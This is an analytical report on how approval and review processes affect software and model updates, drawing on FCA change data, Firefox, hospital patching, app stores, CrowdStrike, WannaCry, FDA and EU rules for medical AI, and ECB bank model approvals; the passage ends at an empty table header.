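Most changes went well. The table uses figures from Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*.

| Type of change | Share that caused an incident | Incidents in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major changes | 3.8% | 2,600 |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% | Not given |

These figures imply that major changes made up about 8% of all changes but caused 19% of the incidents. The incident rate for all other changes was about 1.4%.

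Change advisory boards approved 93% of the major changes in the review, according to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech*. At some firms, the board rejected none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about whether the boards were an effective check.

However, a board that approves most changes can still be very useful. Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and rejects 70. If 3.8% of the other 930 fail, the firm has about 35 incidents. If half of the rejected changes would have failed, the board prevented another 35 and so halved the total. If the rejected changes were no riskier than the rest, it prevented fewer than three. The approval rate is 93% in both cases, so judging the board would require knowing how many of the rejected changes would have failed.

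Even a board that rejects nothing may prevent incidents by making teams prepare more carefully or by keeping changes from interfering with each other. The FCA suggested that boards might act more like "flight control" than a check on quality. Such coordination could be valuable, since *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021) reports that dependence on other projects was the most consistent threat to a successful change. A board that postpones a database upgrade because another team is moving the same data may prevent a failure, even though it approves both changes. But teams could do much of this with a shared calendar, without needing approval.

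Emergency changes can go ahead without the usual checks, yet only 1.5% of them failed, slightly below the average for all changes. This may not be evidence against review. The FCA wasn't sure of the reason, but suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that they may not log further trouble as a new incident when one is already open. The rate was also no better than the roughly 1.4% for changes that were not major.

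### Size, difficulty and old technology

The higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show that firms should split them up. Moyle and colleagues explain that "major" here means high-risk or high-impact, so the label covers difficult changes as well as large ones. Workshop participants blamed the failures on complexity and said such changes were hard to break into smaller parts. Changes required by new regulations were a particular problem.

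Splitting major changes might not reduce incidents even where it is possible. If a firm divided a major change into three parts and each had the 1.4% failure rate of other changes, it would expect 4.2 incidents per hundred original changes instead of 3.8. Splitting would then help only if the smaller failures did less harm or were easier to repair.

According to Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than those with longer release cycles. This agrees with the DORA surveys, but some of the difference may be arithmetic, because splitting the same work into more changes lowers the failure rate even if the number of incidents stays the same.

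The firms that released changes frequently also differed in other ways, any of which could have reduced failures. Among firms that released changes at least once a week, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process. Moyle and colleagues note that firms with frequent changes also tended to use public cloud services more and rely less on old technology.

Old technology was associated with more failed changes and more emergency changes. Some of these systems may be fragile because firms went too long without updating them, which would make each later update riskier. The records can't establish this, since firms may also avoid changing a system because it was always fragile.

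One finding favours formal control. Firms that had governance arrangements for technology change in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. But this compares the arrangements by age rather than strictness, and an old arrangement could be a light one. Firms may also have adopted new arrangements because their changes kept failing, a problem that also affects surveys of approval boards.

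Many changes never reached a firm's own reviewers. Outside suppliers did about 30% of the development work, and most firms did not track suppliers' changes.

### Firefox before and after faster releases

The web browser Firefox allows a comparison within one organisation. Its developer, Mozilla, released a major version about once a year until March 2011, then switched to one every six weeks. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared crash reports and bug records from 2010 and 2011.

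Mozilla tested each new version for six weeks in each of three channels, with about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before releasing it to more than 100 million people. It ran these stages in parallel, so several versions were in testing at once. The interval between updates (*T* in the earlier formula) fell from a year to six weeks, while the delay before release (*L*) was still about 18 weeks.

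| Measure | Slow releases | Rapid releases |
|---|---|---|
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least 50% in almost every version | Under 50% in every version |

The number of new bugs per day and the number of crashes did not differ significantly with faster releases, but the browser tended to crash sooner after people opened it.

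The shorter median repair time covers only the bugs that Mozilla fixed, and a Mozilla engineer told the researchers that the harder ones now "get pushed out to later releases". Leaving out the hard bugs lowers the median even if nobody works any faster. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013) notes that studies disagree about the effect, with one finding that bugs were fixed more slowly under rapid releases and another that they were fixed faster.

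Mozilla was also changing in other ways. The average number of developers active each month rose from 145 to 227. An engineer said that projects to reduce memory use and improve stability began at about the same time as the switch. He or she thought the earlier crashes were probably due to other changes made around the release of Firefox 4.

The comparison also provides little evidence about large releases. Of the 25 "slow" versions in the crash data, 23 were minor ones, which Mozilla released about every four weeks to fix bugs. The new versions, released every six weeks, contained about as much new code as those minor ones, so Khomh and colleagues mostly compared small releases with other small releases.

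The engineers' accounts bear more directly on batching, though only two of the six the researchers contacted replied. They said that under rapid releases developers had less reason to cram unfinished features into a version, because the next one was only weeks away. Releasing often also made it worthwhile to automate the whole process. If that is typical, the cost of each release (*K*) depends partly on how often a team releases, and a team that rarely updates may never find it worthwhile to lower that cost.

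Large organisations no longer had time to check each version before the next one arrived, so Mozilla offered them an extended-support version that it maintained through nine regular releases, or about a year. Organisations that chose it got new features less often but still received patches.

### Security patches in hospitals

A security patch is a useful test of delay because the better version already exists. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) covers an Australian state health agency and the American company that patched the agency's 1,500 servers. The researchers analysed meeting records from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 meetings.

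Of 232 completed tasks, 132 were late by the agency's own standards, such as two weeks for installing a patch, and 57 were on time. The researchers excluded the rest, mostly duplicates or tasks with missing information, so about 70% of the tasks they could assess were late.

They recorded 417 reasons for the delays, or about three per late task:

- Poor coordination between teams, customers and suppliers accounted for 24.9%.
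- Late information or other inputs accounted for 16.8%.
- The complexity of the patches accounted for 13.7%.
- The need for human expertise accounted for 13.4%.
- A lack of staff, equipment or time accounted for 9.6%.
- Organisational approvals and schedules accounted for 7.4%.
- Limits on when a service could be switched off accounted for 6%.

The 7.4% figure is an imprecise measure of approval delays. It includes holidays and periods when the agency banned changes, but leaves out hospitals' permission to restart their servers, which the researchers counted mainly under coordination. Even if every reason in the coordination, organisational and service categories concerned approval, approval would account for 38% of the reasons. Both percentages are shares of reasons for delay, not of time lost. Removing an approval step might not speed up a task that was also waiting for a supplier and a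 specialist.

Individual records show how approval can hold up a task. In June 2018 staff asked for a browser upgrade on some old servers. In September the price quote was waiting for a team's approval, and six weeks later staff still hadn't confirmed that the team had approved it. The agency allowed a week for the task, but it took nearly 11 months.

Asking permission also protected patients. One participant said that even after getting approval, staff always phoned the ambulance service before patching, to avoid shutting down its system in the middle of an operation. The agency had a faster route for dangerous flaws, with a 48-hour target for the most critical patches. Less urgent patches waited for the next monthly cycle.

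More than half of the delays (54%) arose while staff were installing patches, and 15% arose during testing. Faster regulatory clearance would not shorten these delays.

### App updates with and without screening

Apple's and Google's app stores provided something close to a natural experiment in review. In 2013, Apple checked every app and update before release and rejected those that were buggy, unfinished or not very useful, while Google let developers publish immediately. *Updates Management in Mobile Applications* (Comino, Manenti and Mariuzzo, 2018) compared the 1,000 most downloaded apps in each store in five European countries, using monthly data from September 2013 to February 2014.

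Developers updated their apps every 58 days on average in Apple's store and every 13 days in Google's. Theory predicts this gap if review makes updates more burdensome, but Google's Android runs on many more kinds of device, which may also require more frequent updates.

Comino and colleagues estimated that updating an app in Apple's store increased the growth of its downloads by about 26%, or about 15% by a second method. They found little or no effect in Google's store. They suggest that developers have a reason to publish weak updates because an update attracts attention even if it barely improves the app. Apple's screening blocked some of these weak updates.

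Different developers use the two stores, so the researchers also looked only at apps available in both, which removed much of the gap. In Google's store, downloads increased after updates that came out in both stores in the same month, which had presumably passed Apple's checks. Updates that came out only in Google's store had no effect on downloads there.

That result fits the idea that screening improves updates, but it has another plausible explanation. Developers may release important new features in both stores at once and use Google-only updates to fix problems on particular phones. Such a fix might work without attracting new users. The study also counted only first-time installations, so it could not detect benefits to existing users, and it did not measure defects.

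The same data offer weak evidence of staleness. Developers were more likely to update an app after its downloads had fallen in Apple's store, but not in Google's. Comino and colleagues suggest that Apple's developers sometimes held back a finished update until they needed it. If so, screening kept some users on an old version after a better one was ready, though it also raised the quality of the updates they eventually received.

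### CrowdStrike and the lightly checked channel

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to detect attacks. CrowdStrike updated Falcon through two channels with very different checks.

New sensor versions took the slower channel. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes automated tests followed by a staged rollout, first inside the company and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each new version of the Windows sensor also went through a Microsoft certification programme. Falcon's AI models took this channel because they were part of the sensor.

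The faster channel delivered "Rapid Response Content", patterns the sensor uses to detect suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code. An automated validator checked them, but CrowdStrike released them without a staged rollout, and customers could not delay them as they could new sensor versions.

The fault began in the slower channel, with a sensor version that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. It introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because every test used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. Several later content updates also used the wildcard and worked normally. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company as citing those successes, its earlier tests and its trust in the validator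 as reasons for releasing the July files.

One of the July patterns required a real comparison in the 21st field. The pattern passed validation because the validator was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, it read beyond the end of its data and crashed the computer. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

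Lighter checks on content were partly to blame. A staged rollout would probably have revealed the fault on a small number of machines, since a crash is obvious at once. CrowdStrike added staged rollouts for content afterwards. But heavier review before release might not have helped. The full process, including certification, had failed to catch the mismatch in the sensor. Certification covered only the content files that existed at the time, so it could not have tested a pattern written five months later.

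The approval rules are less clearly to blame for the existence of the fast channel. CrowdStrike says it needs the channel to respond to new threats at "operational speed", and its account contains no evidence that it was trying to avoid certification. Certifying each new pattern separately would have left customers exposed to attacks that CrowdStrike already knew how to detect. The company's mistake was to treat a change as low-risk because it contained no code, even though it could still crash the machine.

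### WannaCry and the NHS

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) suffered the opposite failure on May 12, 2017. WannaCry, malicious software that exploited a weakness in Windows to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment. Microsoft had patched the weakness in supported versions of Windows two months earlier. A 2017 investigation by the UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, including some that had shut down their own systems as a precaution.

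Approval rules explain little of this. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but the trusts had not installed the patch. In March and again in April, the NHS's technology agency had told them to install it. A trust didn't need a medical regulator's permission to patch an ordinary office computer, though its own testing and scheduling may have delayed the patch, as they did in Australia.

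Medical equipment was harder to update. Some scanners and other devices had Windows XP built in, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. The manufacturers generally managed this equipment, and the trusts could not update it themselves. They had to wait for a supplier to act, much as they would wait for a regulator under prior approval. Even if a rule exempts security patches from regulatory review, as FDA's guidance usually does in the United States, hospitals must still wait for the manufacturer to test and supply the patch.

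Such devices accounted for a minority of the infections. The National Audit Office also reported that trusts could have protected themselves by managing their internet firewalls better, whether or not they had patched their computers.

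## Regulatory records: updates to medical AI

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a new version of a medical AI product, it publishes the date and a summary of what the company changed. By June 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). The models in these devices are generally locked, so they do not learn from the patients they assess. The company can replace a locked model with a new version but may need the FDA's agreement first.

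### Which changes need a new application

How far a company can depart from the authorised version without a new review depends on where it sells the device and how risky the device is.

| Rules | Changes that need a new review | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| US, moderate-risk devices | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or major changes in intended use | FDA |
| US, highest-risk devices | Any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions | FDA |
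| EU medical device law | Significant changes | A notified body |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned changes that affect compliance with the Act or alter the intended purpose | A notified body, for most medical AI |

Notified bodies are independent organisations that check products against EU law. About 40 of them assess medical devices, whereas the FDA makes the final decision on all American applications.

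*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through the FDA's records up to July 2023. Companies had updated 101 of them at least once, with a median of 17 months between authorisations, but companies reported retraining the model on new data for only six devices. The most common update, which companies made to 55 devices, added a new prediction task. For example, one company extended its wrist-fracture detector to ankles and elbows.

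Six is probably an undercount. For another 22 devices, the company reported changing the model but did not explain how. Even if all 22 changes involved retraining, the total would be only 28 devices, or 7%. Minor retraining may also need no new submission, in which case it would not appear in these records.

Review alone can't explain this pattern, because companies went through it to add features. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have a much stronger economic incentive to market new features than to improve the original model. A new feature can attract customers, while a hospital may never notice that its current model has become less accurate. Cheaper review would make both kinds of update more attractive, but companies might still put new features first.

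Retraining can also do harm. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from one of three American hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 images from another. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, rose by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by an average of 0.176 at the original one. A reviewer who saw results only from the new hospital would have approved an update that made the model much worse at the original hospital.

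The researchers used a simple method, retraining the models only on the new images. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that mixing in some of the old images can limit such losses. Giving each hospital its own version would also avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that FDA's 510(k) rules did not allow companies to retrain a cleared model for each site.

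### Eleven updates to eight products

Yuba and Iwasaki (2023), in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, looked more closely at eight American products that analyse medical images, whose makers had submitted 11 updates in total. The table gives the number of days from the previous approval to the new submission, and from that submission to the FDA's approval.

| Update | Main change | Days before submission | Days in review |
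|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara 1.5 | Fujifilm mammograms | 274 | 110 |
| Transpara 1.6 | 3D mammograms | −18 | 104 |
| Transpara 1.7 | Fujifilm 3D mammograms | 342 | 112 |
| ProFound 2.1 | Siemens 3D mammograms | 232 | 70 |
| ProFound 3.0 | Fewer false alarms | 452 | 73 |
| MammoScreen 2.0 | 3D mammograms | 420 | 191 |
| Accipiolx | New algorithm for detecting brain bleeds | 567 | 84 |
| Viz ICH | GE CT scanners | 314 | 56 |
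| HALO | Philips CT scanners | 201 | 29 |
| GI Genius 2.0 | Fujifilm endoscopes | 75 | 30 |
| IDx-DR | Training mode and other minor changes | 975 | 181 |

On average, companies submitted an update 348 days after the previous approval. The median review took 84 days and the mean 95, so review accounted for about a fifth of the average time between versions. Companies may have waited longer to submit because they expected a review, either saving up changes or putting off applying. For models that drift slowly, this delay could matter more than the review time itself.

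A company can submit a new version while FDA is still reviewing the previous one. The negative figure for Transpara 1.6 means that its maker submitted it 18 days before FDA approved version 1.5.

Eight of the 11 updates added support for a manufacturer's equipment or a new type of image, and none had the stated aim of correcting drift. Such updates can still prevent a similar problem, because a hospital's model may start to receive images unlike those it was trained on when the hospital replaces its scanner. But a hospital that keeps its old scanner may gain nothing from the new version.

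Yuba and Iwasaki cite a test of Transpara version 1.3 on 310 Japanese women in which the software alone had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.816 for radiologists working without it. The three later submissions did not mention this weakness. They listed only new equipment and image types as their aims, though the company may have improved the model at the same time.

The FDA asked for more evidence when an update changed what a product was for. For the move to 3D mammograms, the makers of Transpara and MammoScreen tested how well radiologists read images with and without the software, using 18 radiologists for Transpara and 34 for MammoScreen. For most other updates, the companies tested the software alone on stored images.

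The length of a review did not always match the risk. The IDx-DR update involved no new test of accuracy but took 181 days, six times as long as the update that added Philips scanners to HALO. These are calendar days, so they may include time FDA spent waiting for answers from the company.

Yuba and Iwasaki drew the eight products from 69 authorised devices and included only products that their makers had resubmitted. The 348-day average therefore leaves out companies that froze their models.

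### How a predetermined change control plan works

In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit power to approve some updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes the company intends to make and the performance each must achieve. The maker of a model that predicts hospital deaths might list a yearly retraining and the addition of one blood test.
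2. **A modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks for each test.
3. **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control the risks.

FDA reviews the plan as part of an application for the device itself, so a company with a cleared product must make a new submission to add one. For each later update, the company checks that the change is on the plan's list and that it has followed the protocol. If so, it documents the update and releases it without asking FDA.

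If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the company can't use the plan to release it and will probably need a new submission. If a company departs from its plan, the device it sells can be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

A plan therefore replaces repeated outside reviews with one, followed by the company's own tests. But González and colleagues note that companies still need a full review to give a product a new purpose or make a change that introduces new risks.

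The law also offers some protection against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over successive updates. A company that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one that has a plan must use the existing device's version from before any changes under the plan.

### Few companies have a plan

In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They concluded that the process was generally accessible to companies with different levels of experience and that the barriers to using it remain unidentified, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

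Several explanations are possible. FDA did not issue its final guidance until December 2024, so many companies applied before they knew exactly what it wanted. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, noted that it can be hard to predict which changes a product will need, and warned that companies might do without a plan if preparing one was too burdensome. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* adds that companies could not easily tell whether plans saved anyone time.

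Companies may also have little interest in retraining their models, in which case few would use an easier route. The 5.4% figure can't separate this from the other explanations, because nobody knows how many of the 794 companies wanted to make changes that a plan could cover.

Plans will also make updates harder for outsiders to count, because an update under a plan needs no new submission and so would not appear in a study like Wu and colleagues'. Public information about the plans is also incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements, the three parts of the plan and how the company would notify users, and Eglovitch reports that all four were disclosed for 72% of the plans.

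### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. When scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications and death. FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan.

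The first version used only the CT scan. The second combines the first with a new model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of this information is missing, the system uses only the first version.

The plan required the update to meet the original product's targets: a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The company also had to show that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. It tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

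| Measure | Target | First version | Second version | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed. It correctly identified three more patients with the disease and three more without it. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, which implies that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. An improvement this small could be due to chance. The update also didn't improve detection among patients with well-preserved lung function, who were the hardest to diagnose. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases in that group.

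The test was fairly lenient. With this many patients, a version with sensitivity five points lower would probably still have passed. If the company compares each future version only with the last one, small losses could add up (bio-creep) and bring sensitivity close to the 30% floor. The company had also used the same 300 patients to validate the first version, and reusing a test set makes it easier for a poor update to pass by chance.

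Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, and FDA did not have to see the results before the company released the update. The researchers say that plans greatly shorten a process that could take years, but they do not estimate how much time this one saved. Delaying such a modest improvement by three months would probably have done little harm. However, a company might not bother to submit improvements this small if each one needed a separate application, and the benefits of many small updates could add up.

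### Updates under European law

Companies in Europe have faced longer queues. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of the 35 notified bodies tracked by the consultancy Open Regulatory were offering audits within a year. They say slow and expensive re-approval makes updates infrequent and keeps obsolete systems in use too long. But their only figure for how rarely companies retrain their models is Wu and colleagues' figure for the United States.

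*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead companies to sell devices with static models. It is the most direct recent statement of the case against heavy review in medical AI, but it gives no data on how often this happens. One author works for Philips, which makes medical devices, and another works for a law firm. These ties give them practical knowledge of the problem, but their employers or clients could benefit from lighter rules.

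European review is sometimes less restrictive than FDA review. Hillis and colleagues compared three products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. The European versions could report 124, 10 and 15 findings, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithms for only 5, 2 and 1. American hospitals could therefore use fewer of the functions the companies had already built. The comparison did not measure how accurate the extra findings were, so it is unclear whether patients were less safe without them.

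The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the company defined in advance and included in its technical documentation do not count. A company could therefore describe a yearly retraining in its original application and carry it out later without a new assessment under the Act.

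This helps medical companies less than it seems to, because they must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Hillis and colleagues note that the regulation has no provision for predetermined plans, so the same retraining could still count as a significant change and need a new assessment. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the EU has no equivalent yet of the FDA's plans, and that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains unclear. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices until August 2028.

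Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the developer of a general-purpose AI model may retrain it, which could change how a medical product built on the model behaves without any action by the hospital. The company that sells the product can't define such a change in advance unless the developer tells it what will change.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. If legislators adopt the reform, Freyer and colleagues expect it to become law in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest. They support the plans but note that they cover only foreseeable changes. Judging by American experience, they add, the plans' flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

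The proposal could also create a new way around review. Hospitals can already build devices for their own use without the full assessment that commercial products need, and the proposal would let them share these devices with other hospitals in some circumstances. Freyer and colleagues warn that a commercial developer could reach patients without having its product assessed by supplying the software through a hospital. If an equivalent commercial product appeared, hospitals could keep using their own devices for another ten years.

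### The case for caution

Many AI devices reach the market with little clinical evidence, which makes it risky to let companies change them freely. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA's public summaries for 691 devices authorised up to July 2023. Only six summaries included data from randomised trials, and three included patient outcomes such as survival. Nearly half did not describe a study design.

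Companies had recalled 40 of the devices a total of 113 times, and 85 of those recalls involved software problems. Some devices flipped images left to right, miscalculated doses or brought up the wrong patient's scan. The FDA had also received 489 reports of adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death.

These figures show that medical AI products can fail in dangerous ways, but not how often updates cause these failures. A software fault may have been present since the first version. Many of the devices are large machines with an AI component, and some recalls concerned cracked parts or lubricating grease.

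Something like bio-creep may already occur between products. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through comparison with an earlier device, which may itself have had little clinical testing. Lin and colleagues warn that small increases in risk could build up over several generations. Companies can choose a recalled device for the comparison, and Hillis and colleagues cite research in which devices cleared by comparison with a recalled one were more likely to be recalled themselves.

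Small studies also limit what a review can catch. The median study in Lin and colleagues' sample had 300 participants. If 10% of them had the disease, a five-point fall in sensitivity would mean only one or two more missed cases, which a reviewer could easily attribute to chance. A review based on such a study could take months and still let a harmful update through.

### Harm that nobody reports

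Regulators have little information on the harm from outdated models. The FDA's database of adverse events collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, so it can miss a gradual decline in accuracy. In a later study described by Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety, partly because drift does not count as an adverse event.

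Hospitals could detect some of these changes themselves. Afdideh and colleagues tested a drift detector on patient records from two hospitals. With batches of at least 500 patients, the detector flagged every batch from the second hospital as different and raised no false alarms about the first. But it monitors only a model's inputs, not the accuracy of its predictions.

Their system also evaluates the proposed update and the version in use separately. In one simulated case, it rejected an update as unsafe while raising an alarm about the current model. A review of the update alone would miss the second problem, and rejecting the update would leave patients with a failing model.

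Little data links delayed updates to harm, but researchers might estimate the harm from test results like those for an update to Accipiolx, software that alerts hospital staff to scans that may show bleeding in the brain. In the company's tests, the new algorithm raised sensitivity from 92% to 97%, although the two test sets came from different numbers of hospitals and may not be fully comparable. At those rates, if hospitals scanned 1,000 patients with brain bleeds during the 84-day review, the old version would have missed 80 of them and the new one 30.

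Radiologists still read the scans, so the 50 additional patients would not necessarily have gone undiagnosed. Some would have waited longer for treatment. Working out the harm would require knowing how long they waited, what happened to them, and when the new algorithm was ready. The company submitted it 567 days after the first approval. If it had finished the algorithm months before then, the delay before submission may have harmed more patients than the review did.

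## Regulatory records: bank capital models and government cloud services

Medical regulators have few records of the harm from delayed updates. European bank supervisors haven't measured that harm in their field either, but they have acknowledged that their approval process delayed repairs to deficient models, and they changed the process in 2026. That year, a US programme that authorises cloud services for government agencies began letting providers make most significant changes without asking permission.

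### How a bank's model sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more capital. Each loan has a risk weight, so a €100 loan with a weight of 40% counts as €40 of "risk-weighted assets". The bank must hold capital equal to a set percentage of its total risk-weighted assets.

Banks can use standard risk weights or, with a supervisor's permission, calculate their own using internal models. These models estimate how likely each borrower is to default and, in some cases, how much the bank would lose. A bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does, so its own model can be more accurate. But a model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, which frees money for more lending or for shareholders.

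*Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Beyer and Kund, cites evidence that banks act on this motive. In one study, Behn and colleagues found that interest rates and defaults rose on loans that banks had assessed with their own models, even though the models' risk estimates had fallen. The banks were apparently charging for a risk their models did not show. Beyer and Kund caution that much of this research predates the current rules.

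Makers of medical AI may neglect to retrain a model because they gain little from it, whereas a bank can gain a lot from an update that makes its model less accurate if the errors reduce its capital requirement. The case for outside review of bank models is therefore stronger than it would be if banks only made honest mistakes.

### Waiting for approval

The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks, about 110 in 2023. EU law divides changes to their models into three groups. Material changes need prior approval. Banks must notify the supervisor of less important changes two months in advance, which gives it time to object. They can report minor changes afterwards.

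Until October 2026, a material change usually led to an on-site inspection. According to Beyer and Kund, after the bank applied, model experts examined the new version at the bank's offices and wrote a report that graded each deficiency from F1 (low severity) to F4 (very high). Once the ECB had adopted the findings, the bank had to correct the deficiencies by a deadline. If the model seemed to understate risk, the ECB could also impose a "limitation", which required the bank to hold more capital until it fixed the problem.

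The ECB has given no average approval time, but its *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) describes the time needed as "lengthy" and notes that banks had to maintain several versions of a model while they waited. Banks and other respondents told the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, that some approvals had taken several years. *Less and faster IRB model changes*, a blog post by the consultancy ADVISORI, puts the delay at 12 to 18 months in many cases. Banks want faster approvals and consultancies sell advice on getting them, so these figures are weaker evidence than the ECB's own records would be.

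The European Commission, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), warned that delay "may result in the use of inappropriate models or risk being underestimated". It attributed much of the delay to a shortage of supervisory staff and specialist skills, made worse by applications from banks that had set up in the EU after Brexit. Some banks also caused delay by telling the supervisor just before an inspection, or as it began, that their new model wasn't ready. The supervisor then had to cancel the inspection and could not reassign the inspectors at short notice, so it lost time it could have spent on another bank.

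The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of banks' models in 2025. More than 90% followed applications for a first approval or a material change, according to the ECB (2026). Some of those applications were for changes to address problems the ECB had found in earlier reviews. A bank told to correct a model could therefore have to wait for permission to use the correction.

These figures also imply that supervisors chose the subject of at most seven investigations themselves. The EBA acknowledges in its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) that banks' requests were driving supervisors' agenda and leaving them less able to investigate emerging risks. Heavy review of updates can therefore reduce scrutiny of the models already in use, including any that have become outdated. The simple formula for update intervals does not include this effect.

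How much harm the delays caused is unknown. Waiting is dangerous if the old model understates risk, but if it overstates risk, the bank holds more capital than it needs. Even when the model understates risk, a limitation may offset the error while the bank waits. The Commission's warning describes a plausible harm but cites no bank that got into trouble because of a late approval.

### What inspectors found

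Between 2014 and 2020, 267 inspections ended with the ECB imposing a limitation. Beyer and Kund calculate that these limitations required banks to hold tens of billions of euros in additional capital. Over the same period, the ECB's fines and other sanctions came to only €44.3 million.

The amount of extra capital the ECB required depended on whether a model had any very severe deficiencies. The number of deficiencies did not significantly affect it. The very severe ones were disproportionately about how banks handled data, such as the records used to build and calibrate the models.

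Data errors of this kind are a good argument for outside inspection. If a bank's records omit one default in five, a model built on them will underestimate defaults by about a fifth but appear well calibrated when tested on the same records. An inspector could discover the omission by comparing the records with the original loan files, but not by reading the test results alone. The banks also had their own validation staff during these years, and these internal checks did not prevent severe deficiencies.

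Beyer and Kund counted only inspections that led to a limitation, so the 267 cases don't show how often inspectors find such problems. They note that many banks add a safety margin to their estimates and need no correction. Some of the deficiencies were probably in models already in use, since the ECB was reviewing existing models for much of the period. That review ran from 2016 to 2021 and included 200 investigations at 65 banks.

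Inspectors can find a serious deficiency without holding up the update. They could find the same data error six months after release. The case for inspecting first depends on how much harm the new model could do in those six months, and the ECB's reform is meant to limit that harm.

### Release first, inspect later

Since October 1, 2026, a bank has been able to use a materially changed credit-risk model shortly after submitting a complete application. One of its internal control functions, such as internal audit or the validation unit, must first credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. This condition should make banks less likely to apply before they have finished their work. The ECB still formally approves the change, but it no longer inspects automatically, and any inspection usually comes after the bank starts using the model.

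Until the ECB has inspected a bank's new model, a floor limits how much capital the bank can save by using it. The floor is 98% of the current risk weights for a material change and 100% for an extension to new kinds of loan, so an extension saves no capital until the inspection.

In a simplified example, a bank has lent €100 billion at an average risk weight of 40% and must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, or €4 billion. It proposes one of three model updates. The first lowers the average weight to 32% by understating risk. The second also lowers it to 32%, but correctly, because the old model was too cautious. The third correctly raises it to 48%.

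| Update | Capital with no review | While waiting under the old process | Before inspection under the new process | After an accurate inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
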